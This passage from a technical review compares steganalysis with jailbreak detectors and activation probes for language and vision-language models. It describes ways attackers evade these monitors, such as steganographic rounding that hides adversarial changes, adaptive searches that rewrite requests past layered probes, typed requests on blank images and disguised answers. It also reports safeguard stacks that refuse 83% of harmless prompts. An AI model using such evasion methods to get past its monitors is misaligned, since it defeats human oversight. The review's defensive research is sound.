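Jiayang Liu and colleagues ran a harder test in *Detection based Defense against Adversarial Examples from the Steganalysis Point of View*, using 40,000 photographs and the VGG-16 classifier. They trained an ensemble of Fisher discriminants on either the SPAM features or the much larger spatial rich model (SRM) feature set.

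They also estimated which pixels an attacker would probably change. For attacks that follow the classifier's gradients, they picked 100 categories at random, calculated how strongly each pixel affected the classifier's error for each category, and averaged the results into a map of likely changes. The weighted detectors give more weight to features from the pixels most likely to change, as maxSRM does for hidden messages. The defender can compute the map from a suspect image because the map is much the same before and after an attack.

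The table gives the average of the false-alarm and miss rates for three attacks. FGSM changes the pixels in a single step, here by two grey levels. DeepFool moves the image towards the nearest decision boundary and stops when the label changes. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that works.

| Detector | FGSM | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPAM | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.31 |
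| SPAM, weighted | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| SRM | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| SRM, weighted | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Earlier detector using the classifier's activations | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.47 |

The rich model helped most against the Carlini–Wagner attack, where SPAM was weakest. The activation detector did little better than guessing against the same attack. This favours pixel evidence, although a single 2017 detector built for image classifiers is weak evidence about today's activation monitors.

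Liu and colleagues tested each detector on the attack it was trained on. They suggest running several detectors side by side, since a defender won't know which attack to expect, but this would add false alarms. Their four weighted SRM detectors, including one for a repeated version of FGSM, each wrongly flagged between 2% and 8% of ordinary photographs. If those errors were independent, about 16% of ordinary photographs would trigger at least one detector.

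### Is a detector safe because it isn't a neural network?

Attackers had already beaten several neural-network detectors by following the gradients of both the detector and the classifier. Liu and colleagues claimed that nobody could do this directly to their detector, because it combines hand-designed features with an ensemble of Fisher discriminants. They left open how someone might attack it by other means.

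The history of steganography gives this claim little support. HUGO's designers evaded SPAM without using any detector's gradients, and Ma and colleagues initially evaded maxSRM and its ensemble with gradients from a different detector. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) found that a detector using SPAM features failed against an attack aimed at it, but did not test the rich-model version.

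### Steganography on the attacker's side

Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020), in *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses*, gave both attacker and defender steganographic tools. For the defender, they trained three detectors on 15,651 pairs of original and FGSM images: the neural network SRNet, the SRM, and a colour version of the SRM with 18,157 features. They set each detector's threshold to allow 5% false alarms.

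The SRM detected 65% to 80% of the adversarial images that four ordinary attacks produced against a newer classifier, EfficientNet-b0. The colour version of the SRM detected 81% to 92%, and SRNet detected 93% to 95%. SRNet detected the three attacks missing from its training data about as well as it detected FGSM.

Bonnet et al. could not reproduce the high SRM accuracy reported by Liu et al. They suggest that their attacks changed the images less, or that rounding the pixels to whole numbers made a difference. Their measurements fit the first explanation. The typical difference between their FGSM images and the originals was 0.7 grey levels per colour value, compared with two in the weakest FGSM test by Liu et al. For PGD it was only 0.2, equivalent to changing about 5% of the values by one. An ordinary stego image at 0.4 bpp can have more changed values than that.

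For the attacker, Bonnet and colleagues used the rounding step to make the changes harder to detect. An attack usually calculates fractional changes, but an image file stores whole numbers, so each value can be rounded up or down. They chose the roundings with the lowest steganographic cost, an estimate of how detectable a change is, provided the classifier still gave the wrong label. They tried HILL's costs, costs based on a statistical model of image noise (MiPod), and GINA, a method that also favours changes in the same direction across neighbouring pixels and colour channels.

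| Rounding of PGD images | Typical change, in grey levels | Caught by colour SRM | Caught by SRNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without steganographic costs | 0.22 | 81% | 93% |
| HILL | 0.24 | 75% | 86% |
| MiPod | 0.26 | 75% | 84% |
| GINA | 0.43 | 5% | 44% |
| GINA, with more values to choose from | 0.60 | 4% | 21% |

The colour SRM was useless against GINA, since the detectors also flag 5% of unaltered images. The chance that an attack would fool both the classifier and SRNet rose from 5.9% to 69.9%. GINA's images contained larger changes than the others but were much harder to detect. How the attacker arranged the changes mattered more here than their size, although Schöttle and colleagues had expected larger changes to be easier to find.

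Bonnet and colleagues conclude that steganography helps the attacker more than the defender. Their experiment doesn't fully support this, because all three detectors were trained only on FGSM images and retraining on the steganographic versions was left for later work. Retraining sharply lowered a network's error in Fan and colleagues' tests on stego images, though it might not help as much against GINA.

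### Newer tests on vision-language models

More recent detectors use pixel statistics to identify images made to jailbreak vision-language models. *FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) computes 51 features from each image. Of these, 39 describe how brightness changes from pixel to pixel, and nine describe the balance of fine and coarse detail. A small standard classifier then labels the image as adversarial or not.

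In their jailbreak test, accuracy was 86.8% when the attack could change each pixel by up to 16 grey levels, 94.8% at 64 levels and 98.2% with no limit. Each figure rests on only about 200 test images. The 13% error rate at 16 levels is also much higher than the SRM's 2% against FGSM at two levels. The attacks and photographs differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a richer set of pixel features would be worth trying on jailbreak images.

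In *DE-FIVE*, Zhong, Sharma and colleagues (2026) test a detector that uses only two numbers from an image's Fourier transform, which separates coarse patterns from fine detail. One is the ratio of energy in fine detail to that in coarse patterns. The other, spectral entropy, measures how evenly the image's content is spread over all scales. On jailbreak images for LLaVA-1.6, the ratio had an AUC of 0.65, the entropy 0.84 and their average 0.87. A detector that used the vision encoder's internal values instead reached 0.93, and combining it with the Fourier-based score gave 0.95.

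Yang and colleagues say adversarial changes tend to strengthen an image's fine detail, while Zhong and colleagues base their score on earlier findings that such changes weaken it. Both could be right about different attacks. A trained classifier can learn either pattern, but a fixed score based on one could rate attacks that produce the other as less suspicious than ordinary photographs.

Neither paper reports a test against an attacker who knows about the detector. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) shows how much this knowledge can matter, using a detector for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. This detector uses CLIP's responses rather than pixels. It compares an image with a fixed set of text prompts and reduces the similarities to 43 numbers. On a standard set of small photographs, it had an AUC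 of 0.99 against ordinary PGD. In a separate comparison, its AUC was 0.82 against attacks that took the detector into account, though it still beat four older methods under the same conditions.

An attacker can also use actual steganography, hiding a harmful request in an image for a model to extract. *Stego Battlefield* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight steganalysis detectors on images containing hidden harmful text or pictures. Each detector was scored by F1, which combines the share of stego images caught with the share of flagged images that are stego images; 1 is perfect. For text hidden in a varied set of photographs, the two best neural networks averaged 0.97, while the SRM with an ensemble averaged only 0.58. The detectors had trained on these hiding methods and image sources, and their performance fell sharply on unfamiliar ones.

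### What pixels cannot show

A pixel detector can find fine-scale changes to an image, but those changes may not come from an attack. Bonnet and colleagues note that other researchers have used rich models to detect blurring, brightness correction and pasted-in objects. A detector trained only on untouched photographs and adversarial images might therefore flag a harmless photograph that someone had edited with a filter.

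Many jailbreaks also involve no fine-scale changes to the image. An attacker can type a harmful request onto a blank picture, or pair an unaltered photograph of a chemical with a question about how to misuse it. In tests by Wei and colleagues, a blank image with nothing hidden in its pixels weakened LLaVA's refusals.

The attacks in *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* show how much a pixel detector could miss. Two of the five, VAJM and UMK, use gradients to change the image, which makes them natural targets for steganalysis, but UMK also computes a misleading text prefix that a pixel detector would never see. A third, HADES, combines computed changes with a specially constructed picture. The other two, MML and JOOD, disguise the request, and anything odd about their images is in the content. JOOD disguises it by transforming the input into something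 unlike the model's training data.

Retraining a pixel detector on more examples would not solve this problem. Screenshots of a bread recipe and of instructions for making a poison can have nearly identical pixel statistics, so a detector can only tell them apart by what the words mean.

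## Rich features and ensembles applied to activations

Pixel statistics don't capture what an image means, so a defender still needs an activation monitor and has to make it harder to evade. Steganalysts answered HUGO by measuring many more properties of each image and training ensembles of classifiers. They also combined features from different sources and retrained their detectors on new hiding methods. A defender can try all these methods on activations, but each worked in steganalysis under a particular condition.

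### Reading more of the network

Rich models worked because they measured some of what HUGO's distortion function left out. Measuring more activations should help in the same way if jailbreaks leave traces outside the monitored direction.

Extra features can make information easier for a simple classifier to use, even when they add no new information. The 34,671 features of the spatial rich model (SRM), for example, all come from the same pixels. Features from several layers of a network could help in the same way, even though the network calculates each layer from the one before, and someone with all of layer 10's activations could work out layer 20 without seeing the input again.

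Cunningham and colleagues compared probes that read different numbers of layers in Claude Sonnet 4. The probe on all layers had the lowest attack success rate, about 1.4%. The test attacks came from people whose attempts were never in the training data. But the attacks were a fixed set, so the result doesn't show that a probe on many layers is harder to fool than a probe on one layer when an attacker targets the probe itself.

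The best token position for a probe depends on the attack. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B with 17 datasets, holding out each in turn for testing. On one set of harmful requests, a probe at the last token of the whole prompt caught 65%, and a probe at the last token of the user's message caught 43%. For attacks hidden in emails, the first probe caught 29% and the second caught 71%. This is a reason to read both positions, although Fomin tested them separately. Averaging over every position is a poor substitute, since Azov and colleagues found that the last position alone did better in three of four combinations of model and input type.

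A defender can also change the activations that the detector reads, which a steganalyst can't do with a photograph. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, added a short instruction after the user's message, telling the model to classify the input as malicious or benign, and read the activations at the end of that instruction. The software then discards the instruction, so the answer the user receives doesn't change. On attack datasets left out of training, this raised the average AUC by 3.8 points on Llama-3.1-8B and 3.2 on Gemma-4-12B, but only 0.6 on Qwen3.5-9B, where the probe was already close to its ceiling. Replacing "malicious" and "benign" with the labels A and B worked nearly as well on Llama and Gemma, so the gain came mainly from making the model classify the input, not from the wording of the labels.

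These comparisons used text inputs, except the one by Azov and colleagues, which included images. On vision-language models, the detector that Liang and colleagues built from many layers did well on six unfamiliar attacks. *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025), which studied the related problem of recognising images unlike those a model was trained on, found that combining layers could help but that the best combination differed between datasets. A defender who picks layers using known attacks may therefore pick the wrong ones for a new attack.

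*Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes a monitor that measures activations along the refusal direction at several layers and token positions. It compares the resulting profile with those of ordinary harmless and openly harmful inputs, and flags the input as a likely jailbreak if its profile fits neither group. An attacker who lowers the refusal signal at only one layer could make the profile more anomalous.

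### Linear and nonlinear probes

Unlike a linear probe, which can only add up weighted activations, a nonlinear probe can flag an input when two activations that normally rise and fall together diverge, whichever is higher. Some of the SRM's filters are also nonlinear.

Nonlinear probes gain little over linear ones when the test data resemble the training data. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) compared a linear probe with several nonlinear ones on four language models, using training and test prompts from the same benchmark. The best nonlinear probe raised F1 by between 0.04 and 1.5 points out of 100.

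A more flexible classifier can perform worse on unfamiliar data. When Fomin held out each dataset in turn, a small neural network had a pooled AUC of 0.841, compared with 0.912 for the linear probe. The network was at least as accurate as the probe on 13 of the 17 datasets, but it caught only 46% of the email attacks, compared with 71% for the probe.

A longer list of features didn't reliably help either. Fomin also used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation vector as a much longer list in which most entries are zero. It turned Llama's 4,096 activations at one layer into 131,072 features, and a linear probe on these had an AUC of only 0.838. On Gemma-3-27B, the autoencoder's features gave an accuracy of 76%, against 68% for the raw activations.

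*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) argues that, in the worst case, making a probe nonlinear only helps it memorise its training examples. The proof concerns deceptive models whose behaviour depends on a trigger as unpredictable as a cryptographic function. Jailbreaks need not involve such a trigger, so the argument rules out a guarantee that nonlinear probes will generalise but is little evidence of how well they work in practice.

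How a probe combines token positions can matter more than whether it is linear. This table uses results for the cyberattack probes that Kramár and colleagues trained on data containing neither the known jailbreaks nor the stories.

| Probe | Known jailbreaks missed | Attacks rewritten as stories missed | False alarms on harmless conversations about security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 70% | 48% | 8% |
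| Linear, highest running average | 3% | 14% | 75% |
| Attention probe | 2% | 43% | 3% |

Both linear probes learn their direction the same way, so the fall from 70% to 3% comes from how they combine the tokens. The attention probe passes the activations through a small neural network and learns how much weight to give each token. It caught the known jailbreaks about as well as the second linear probe did and raised far fewer false alarms. On the stories, it missed almost as many attacks as the simplest probe did.

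### Ninety-nine probes on 131,072 features

LLaVA-1.5-7B has 32 layers, each with 4,096 activations per position. The last position alone gives 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 features, nearly four times as many as in the SRM.

Suppose a defender copies the steganalysts' ensemble and trains 99 linear probes, each on 2,000 of these features chosen at random. The share of features that at least one probe reads is about

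1 − (1 − 2,000/131,072)⁹⁹ ≈ 0.78

The ensemble uses about 102,500 features, most of them in only one or two probes, and leaves out the other 28,500. Covering 99% of the features would take about 300 probes.

In steganalysis, this arrangement solved a training problem. A Fisher discriminant on all 131,072 features would need a covariance matrix with 17 billion entries, whereas each small probe needs one with 4 million. A defender can avoid the large matrix, because standard training methods can learn the 131,073 parameters of a linear probe on the full set in small steps. Anthropic's all-layer probe is of this kind, and Cogranne and colleagues found in 2015 that one regularised linear classifier could match the steganalysts' ensemble. The 99 small probes would also take slightly more work to run than the single probe, because they have 198,000 weights in total.

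Voting also does little to constrain an attacker. Averaging the 99 scores produces another weighted sum of activations, so the attacker again has only one direction to evade. Even if the attacker had to keep every score at a harmless value, there would be only 99 conditions to meet and 338,688 colour values to adjust. This doesn't prove that a suitable image exists, but it gives no reason to expect the number of probes to make the detector safe.

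Voting improves accuracy when the voters make different mistakes. Activations are redundant, so a probe on a random subset may do nearly as well as a probe on all of them, but probes on different subsets will probably make many of the same mistakes. When Fomin removed 14 of the sparse autoencoder's features that the probe had relied on as shortcuts, the AUC changed by only 0.1 points because other features compensated. An attack that makes the model misread a harmful request as harmless can also affect every probe at once, because they all use that model's activations.

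### Two probes under attack

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested two linear probes on Vicuna-7B, an older text model that is fairly easy to jailbreak. One probe read a middle layer and the other an early layer. For each defence, an automated search that took that defence into account rewrote 100 harmful requests until they got past it.

Without any defence, the search obtained harmful answers in 74% of attempts. The rate was 73% against the middle-layer probe, 75% against the early-layer probe and 75% against both together, so adding the second probe did not help. The middle-layer probe flagged 89 of the 100 requests in their original wording but none of the rewritten ones.

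The experiment doesn't establish that the probes failed together because they share a network. The early-layer probe was a poor harm detector to begin with. Its AUC was 0.64 for telling harmful requests from harmless ones and 0.87 for telling two harmless collections apart. Some requests were also easier to get answered than others. The correlation in which requests succeeded was 0.62 between two separate searches against the undefended model and 0.65 between searches against the two probes, a difference too small to mean anything.

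*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) offers a looser comparison, in which developers lower the probe scores by training the model instead of changing the input. Here too, adding probes of the same kind made little difference. The trade-off between harmfulness and general ability was similar with one probe or 16 at the same layer, and with linear or nonlinear probes.

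### Detectors that look at different things

Suppose two detectors miss fractions p₁ and p₂ of a fixed set of attacks. The fraction that gets past both is

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. If each misses 20% and the misses are independent, 4% of the attacks get through. With a correlation of 0.6, it is 13.6%, and with a correlation of 1, the second detector is useless.

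Detectors that use different evidence are more likely to have a low correlation. In tests by Liang and colleagues on LLaVA-1.6, GradSafe, which uses the model's gradients instead of its activations, had an AUC of 0.99 on the MML attack and 0.03 on UMK. HiddenDetect had AUCs of 0.33 and 0.84 on the same attacks. A system using both detectors might catch both attacks, but if it simply averaged their scores, a mistaken, very low score from one could cancel out a high score from the other.

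Low correlation on a fixed set of attacks isn't enough against someone who searches for an input that passes every detector. The earlier linear example shows what else the defender needs. In that example, moving the activations one unit along a direction *u* makes the model answer, and the attacker has to keep the monitored readings fixed. Now suppose the defender monitors several mutually perpendicular directions, each with a cosine of 0.5 with *u*.

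| Monitored directions | Shift needed with all readings fixed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 2.00 |
| 4 | Impossible |

Four copies of the same direction would leave the shift at 1.15. A direction perpendicular to *u* would also add nothing, even if it differed from the others. The detectors therefore have to differ from one another, and each has to measure something the attack depends on.

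Pixel statistics meet this requirement for only some attacks. An attacker who computes small changes to a photograph has to evade the pixel detector and the activation monitor at once, and changes that help against one may hurt against the other. If the attacker instead types the request onto a blank picture, they have to evade only the activation monitor. In the closest test, Zhong and colleagues combined Fourier statistics with the vision encoder's internal values and found only a small gain on images not designed to evade either.

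A separate classifier processes the same request as the probe, but with a different network. Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic found that combining the two worked better than using either alone. They chose the weights for that comparison on the test set, which slightly inflates the combination's score, but equal weights did almost as well.

Checking the answer should constrain an attacker more, because an attack succeeds only if it produces a harmful answer. An attacker can ask for the answer in disguised language, so Cunningham and colleagues built a classifier that reads the answer together with the request. People trying to break this system found two serious weaknesses in 226,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 attempts against an earlier system that checked requests and answers separately. At the earlier rate, 226,000 attempts would turn up about four weaknesses on average,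 and two or fewer about one time in five by chance, so the improvement is plausible but uncertain.

There is better evidence that such evasion makes the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues used hard multiple-choice science questions to test two attacks that split up the request and disguise the answer. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 32% under one attack and to 49% under the other. An attacker who evades an output check this way may therefore receive worse instructions, although the gap between the two attacks suggests that a better disguise could reduce accuracy less.

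### When a stack of detectors disappoints

Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked seven safeguards at once: the two probes, two checks for odd-looking text, an instruction that made the model more likely to refuse, a method that votes over slightly altered copies of the prompt, and a guard model, which is a separate network trained to classify requests and answers.

The guard model provided nearly all of the protection. Alone, it reduced the attack's success rate from 74% to 3%. The full stack reduced it to 2%, but the 1-point difference could be due to chance. Without the guard, the other six components together still let through 57% of attempts, compared with 65% for the best of them alone. Testing the six separately and counting only the requests that got past every one would have predicted 47%. That prediction was too low because an attacker targeting the whole stack can search for inputs that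 evade all of its components at once.

Even the guard's 3% depended on the attack. When a language model rewrote the requests instead, 19% of attempts got past the guard, although this search tried only about a thirtieth as many candidates as the first. The guard flagged the first search's stock phrases as a jailbreak but could classify the rewritten requests as harmless.

The stack also refused 83% of harmless prompts that resembled the harmful ones, while the undefended model refused 8%. The instruction to refuse more readily raised the rate to 39% by itself, which accounts for a good part of the increase. Some refusals came from combining the safeguards. Out of 100 harmless prompts, the stack refused 23 that no single safeguard would have refused.

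### Retraining on the latest attack

Retraining worked well for wardens, as in Fan and colleagues' tests, because wardens could make as many examples of a new hiding method as they wanted. A defender can do the same with an automated attack once somebody has found it, but may have only a few examples of jailbreaks that people invent by hand.

Adding training examples can greatly reduce one kind of error without helping much with others. The attention probe that Kramár and colleagues trained on short prompts missed 88% of attacks hidden in very long ones. After they added long prompts to the training data, it missed 1.3%. But its miss rate fell only from 43% to 36% on attacks rewritten as stories, and it rose slightly on known jailbreaks, from 2.4% to 3.3%. Training also cost 22 times as much. Changing the features, by combining the tokens in a new way, achieved nearly the same overall error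 without any long prompts in training.

Training on related attacks sometimes helps a probe recognise an unfamiliar one, but it can also make the probe worse. Two of Fomin's datasets contain openly harmful requests. The probe was right 71% of the time when one was in training and the other was held out, but only 45% of the time when both were held out. However, accuracy on the email attacks improved by about 10 points when Fomin removed two other collections of hidden instructions from the training data.

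One reason is that a probe can learn what a dataset looks like instead of what makes its contents harmful. Fomin could tell which dataset an input came from with 89% accuracy, using only Llama's activations. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that probes with more than 98% accuracy on familiar data lost between 15 and 99 percentage points on unfamiliar data. A monitor retrained on a recent jailbreak may therefore have learned mostly the jailbreak's format.

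Steganalysts reduce this problem by training on each cover together with its stego version, so the detector can't use the subject of the picture to tell them apart. Huang and colleagues did the same with photographs and their adversarial versions. A prompt-based jailbreak has no natural cover, but a defender could put harmless questions into the jailbreak's format and train on both. Keeping older attacks in the training set would also make it harder for an attacker to succeed by reusing one, though it wouldn't prepare the monitor for new attacks.

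### Which countermeasures carry over

In the table, "tested" means that an experiment on activations, or on a system that uses them, supports the verdict. "Conjecture" means the verdict is inferred from steganalysis or related experiments.

| Countermeasure | Condition for success | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| More layers and positions | The attack leaves traces outside the features it keeps normal | All layers beat fewer on attacks from new people (Cunningham and colleagues); the best position varies (Fomin) | Tested on fixed attacks: worth doing. Conjecture: also hinders attackers who adapt |
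| Nonlinear probes | The useful combinations also appear in new attacks | Gains of up to 1.5 points on familiar data; a lower pooled AUC on unfamiliar data | Tested: mixed, and how the probe combines tokens may matter more |
| Many probes on random subsets | The full feature set is too large to train on, or the probes make different mistakes | One linear probe can use every layer; two probes did no better than one under attack (Alotaibi and Ahmed) | Conjecture: little gain over one regularised probe |
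| Pixel statistics beside the monitor | The attack needs fine-scale changes to the image | AUC rose from 0.93 to 0.95 on fixed attacks (Zhong and colleagues) | Tested: a small gain for computed images. Conjecture: constrains attackers who adapt. No help against typed requests |
| A separate classifier or output check | It errs on different inputs and measures something the attack needs | Probe and classifier together beat either alone; disguising answers made them less accurate | Tested: the best-supported addition, but its strength varies with the attack |
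| Retraining on new attacks | The defender has enough examples, with harmless inputs to match | Misses in long prompts fell from 88% to 1.3% (Kramár and colleagues) | Tested: works on what was added. Transfer to other attacks is unreliable |

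## Unfamiliar inputs, false alarms and fair tests

Researchers usually test a detector on harmless inputs much like those in its training data, and use about as many attacks as harmless inputs. In use, the detector receives unfamiliar inputs, and attacks are rare. Either difference can make a detector with a low error rate in tests useless in practice.

### Photographs from another camera

In steganalysis, source mismatch is a difference between the covers a detector was trained on and those it is used on. *Cover-source mismatch in steganalysis* (Mallet, Beneš and Cogranne, 2024) reviews more than 100 papers on the problem. It treats every step that produces a cover as part of its source, from the camera and its settings to the software that develops and compresses the picture.

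In one cited study, a change of camera raised the error rate from 15% to that of random guessing. Software matters too. When researchers developed raw files with three different programs, using only basic settings, the correlation between two JPEG coefficients almost reversed from one program to another.

The loss can be this large because embedding changes an image very little, while photographs from different sources differ a lot. For example, a detector might use one feature that has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in covers from camera A. If embedding raises the mean to 2 and the detector flags values above 1, P_E is 0.16. If covers from camera B have a mean of 3, the detector flags 98% of them and nearly all stego images from that camera, so its average error there is 0.49.

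The organisers of the BOSS contest tested for this in 2010. They made all the training images from raw camera files with the same script, but added some photographs to the test set that the camera had saved as JPEGs. Every competitor did much worse on those. The winning team's 80.3% covers both kinds of image, so the team detected HUGO more accurately than that in familiar photographs and less accurately in unfamiliar ones.

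One remedy, feature centring, takes a batch of images from the same source and subtracts their average features from each. In the example, subtracting 3 from the values for camera B restores the original error rate. But the batch may contain stego images. If half the images in the batch carry a message, the average is 4, and the detector misses half of the stego images. If all of them do, they look just like centred covers. Steganalysts have also tried combining several classifiers into an ensemble. On photographs from Flickr, simple forms of centring and ensembles reduced the loss considerably but did not eliminate it.

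### Harmless inputs that look like attacks

An activation monitor can make the same mistake with harmless inputs unlike those in its training data. SALLIE classifies an unfamiliar input by whichever stored examples are closest. Learning to Detect flags unusual patterns of scores, which harmless inputs can also produce.

There is some reason to expect that unfamiliar inputs will cause less trouble for activation monitors than for steganalysis. Mallet and colleagues point out that how the data was recorded matters less to a detector that looks for meaning than to one that looks for the extremely weak traces of a hidden message. But unfamiliar topics and formats may cause problems for a monitor, as unfamiliar cameras do for a steganalyst.

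The best measurements come from Azov and colleagues, who set the thresholds of SALLIE and several competitors so that each flagged at most 0.1% of the harmless inputs in a validation set. The table shows the results on new harmless inputs. RCS-KCD is another detector that compares activations with stored examples.

| Detector | False alarms, text | False alarms, images |
|---|---|---|
| SALLIE on Phi-3.5 | 0.5% | 11% |
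| SALLIE on Gemma 3 | 6% | 0% |
| RCS-KCD on Phi-3.5 | 32% | 9% |
| RCS-KCD on Gemma 3 | 4% | 34% |
| HiddenDetect | 2% | 0% |

HiddenDetect's low false-alarm rates are less impressive because it also missed all the image jailbreaks and 91% of the image injections. PIShield, a detector for text injections, flagged every harmless input, so its threshold evidently did not transfer to these inputs.

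False alarms also cluster. Most of SALLIE's false alarms on Gemma 3 came from just two collections of ordinary text. A monitor with an overall false-alarm rate of 6% might therefore block some users constantly and others hardly ever.

Other teams report averages instead of false-alarm rates. Wei and colleagues found that harmless inputs from four datasets averaged near zero along their jailbreak direction. Liang and colleagues tested their detector on harmless questions about art, computer science and mathematics, which were unlike its training data. On LLaVA-1.6, average scores by subject ranged from 0.03 to 0.11, below the threshold of 0.25, while every attack averaged at least 0.48.

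These results are encouraging, but false alarms come from the highest harmless scores, which can rise without changing the average. If harmless scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, about 1% of them exceed 2.3. With the same mean and a standard deviation of 2, about 12.5% do.

A steganalyst rarely knows the opponent's source of covers, but a company can set its monitor's threshold on its own traffic. If only 100 requests in a million are attacks, flagging the top 0.1% of all scores keeps the overall false-alarm rate to about 0.1% without any labelling. The rate may still be higher for some kinds of user, and this method doesn't measure how many attacks the monitor catches.

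### A million requests and 100 attacks

A false-alarm rate that sounds low can still be too high when attacks are rare. For example, a monitor might catch 95 of the 100 attacks in a million requests. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would also flag 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless requests, so only about 1 alarm in 106 would be real. At 0.01%, it would flag about 100 harmless requests, and about half of the alarms would be real.

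P_E barely distinguishes these two monitors because it is calculated as if half of all requests were attacks. Their average error rates are 0.03 and 0.025, so both have a P_E below 0.04.

How many false alarms a company can accept depends on what an alarm does. A rate of several per cent may be fine if an alarm only sends the request to a second classifier, as in Anthropic's system, but would be intolerable if every alarm blocked a user.

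AUC has a similar weakness, because it averages over all thresholds, including ones that nobody would use. Liang and colleagues' detector had an AUC of 0.965 on the MML attack against LLaVA-1.6. But at a false-alarm rate of 1%, it caught none of the MML attacks on any of the three models, so the highest-scoring 1% of harmless inputs must have scored above all of them. At the team's usual threshold, which they set to flag about 10% of harmless inputs, the F1 on LLaVA-1.6 was 0.955, so the detector must have caught at least 91% of the MML attacks.

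At the 1% false-alarm rate, the detector's average detection rate across all six attacks was 49% on LLaVA-1.6, 72% on CogVLM and 76% on Qwen2.5-VL. It still did better on average than the five detectors the team compared it with. In the stream of a million requests, the LLaVA-1.6 version would raise about 200 false alarms for every attack it caught.

### Detectors for rare messages

Steganalysts ran into this problem when they considered searching the internet. *The Need for Steganalysis in Image Distribution Channels* reports that users upload 95 million photographs to Instagram on an average day. A detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag 950,000 of them.

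In *Towards dependable steganalysis*, Pevný and Ker (2015) tested how low the false-alarm rate could go, using about 4 million covers from some 43,000 Flickr users. The stego images were easy to detect because each carried 0.5 bpac hidden with nsF5. Pevný and Ker measured the false-alarm rate at the threshold that catches half of the stego images, instead of measuring P_E.

They also changed the ensemble by giving all the voters the same false-alarm rate and then choosing how many votes to require, instead of minimising each voter's average error and letting the majority decide. In another version, they also trained the voters with a penalty that rises exponentially as a cover's score approaches and passes that of a typical stego image. The last column of the table applies their error rates to a million images, 100 of them stego images.

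| Ensemble | Misses | False alarms | Average error | Real alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual thresholds | 0.13% | 0.91% | 0.005 | 100 of 9,169 |
| New thresholds | 45.8% | 0.033% | 0.229 | 54 of 380 |
| New thresholds and exponential penalty | 51.2% | 0.0056% | 0.256 | 49 of 104 |

The usual ensemble is about 50 times better than the last detector by average error, but only about 1% of its alarms would be real, compared with almost half of the last detector's. The last detector raised one false alarm per 18,000 covers, which would still mean about 5,300 false alarms a day on Instagram. Pevný and Ker describe what they caught as "lousy, very high-bit rate, steganography", so a careful hider would be much harder to find at that false-alarm rate.

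This trade-off is harder to justify for a monitor. A warden with an independent 50% chance of catching each of Alice's stego images would miss ten in a row only 0.1% of the time, but a jailbreaker needs to get past a monitor only once to get the answer. Missing half of all attacks is therefore a much bigger failure for a monitor, unless the company mainly wants to find and ban the accounts responsible.

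Matching the training data to the source won't remove every false alarm either. In *Effect of Acquisition Noise Outliers on Steganalysis*, Kaziakhmedov, Fridrich and Bas (2025) took photographs from a single camera and simulated its sensor noise, so they knew how much each pixel would normally vary. In covers that a detector had confidently called stego images, they picked out pixels where the noise happened to be unusual and where a hider would be likely to make a change. Altering a fairly small number of those pixels by one grey level made the detector classify the cover correctly. Adding such outliers to a cover that the detector had confidently passed could turn it into a false alarm. They chose the pixels without consulting the detector, so chance variation in sensor noise seems to explain some false alarms.

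Low false-alarm rates are also hard to measure. If a detector flags none of *n* harmless inputs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Liang and colleagues' main test had 400 harmless inputs, so even with no false alarms, the true rate could be as high as about 0.75%. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 harmless inputs with no false alarms, and the result holds only for the kind of input tested. Where steganalysts control the source, they can sometimes predict the rate instead. For a fixed JPEG compressor, a network's scores on covers follow a bell curve closely enough that steganalysts can set a threshold in advance for rates as low as one in 10,000.

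### Contests and benchmarks

BOSS made detectors easy to compare because every team attacked the same program at the same payload and classified the same test images. The unfamiliar JPEGs also exposed a weakness that a test set drawn from the training source would have hidden. But HUGO stayed fixed, so the contest measured how fast detectors could improve against one program, not how steganographers would respond.

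The contest also produced BOSSbase, which became the standard image set for designing and testing hiding methods. *Toss that BOSSbase, Alice!* (2016) tested four of these methods, WOW, S-UNIWARD, HILL and MiPOD, on two other versions of the collection, and their ranking changed dramatically. BOSSbase images are photographs that have been shrunk. When the photographs were cropped instead, all four methods were almost equally secure against the spatial rich model. On images that had previously been JPEGs, WOW was the most secure, whatever the JPEG quality.

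Adjusting each method's settings to the new images made all four more secure, especially on the former JPEGs, which suggests that the default settings suited BOSSbase in particular. The ranking still depended on the image source, so a designer who compared the four only on BOSSbase could have picked the wrong one for other photographs.

Tests of activation monitors allow the same kind of overfitting. For five of the six attacks, Liang and colleagues took the harmful requests from MM-SafetyBench and all the harmless inputs from another collection, MM-Vet2. A detector could do well partly by telling the two collections apart. They later repeated the test with 517 harmless inputs and, for several attacks, more than 1,600 attack inputs. The average AUCs hardly changed, but this mainly rules out luck in the sampling, because the harmless inputs and most of the harmful requests came from the same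 two collections as before.

Other detectors were less stable in that larger test. On Qwen2.5-VL, GradSafe's AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.60 on FC-Attack, which puts the request into a flowchart. With hundreds of examples, that drop is far too large to be chance, so the added inputs probably differed in some way that affected GradSafe.

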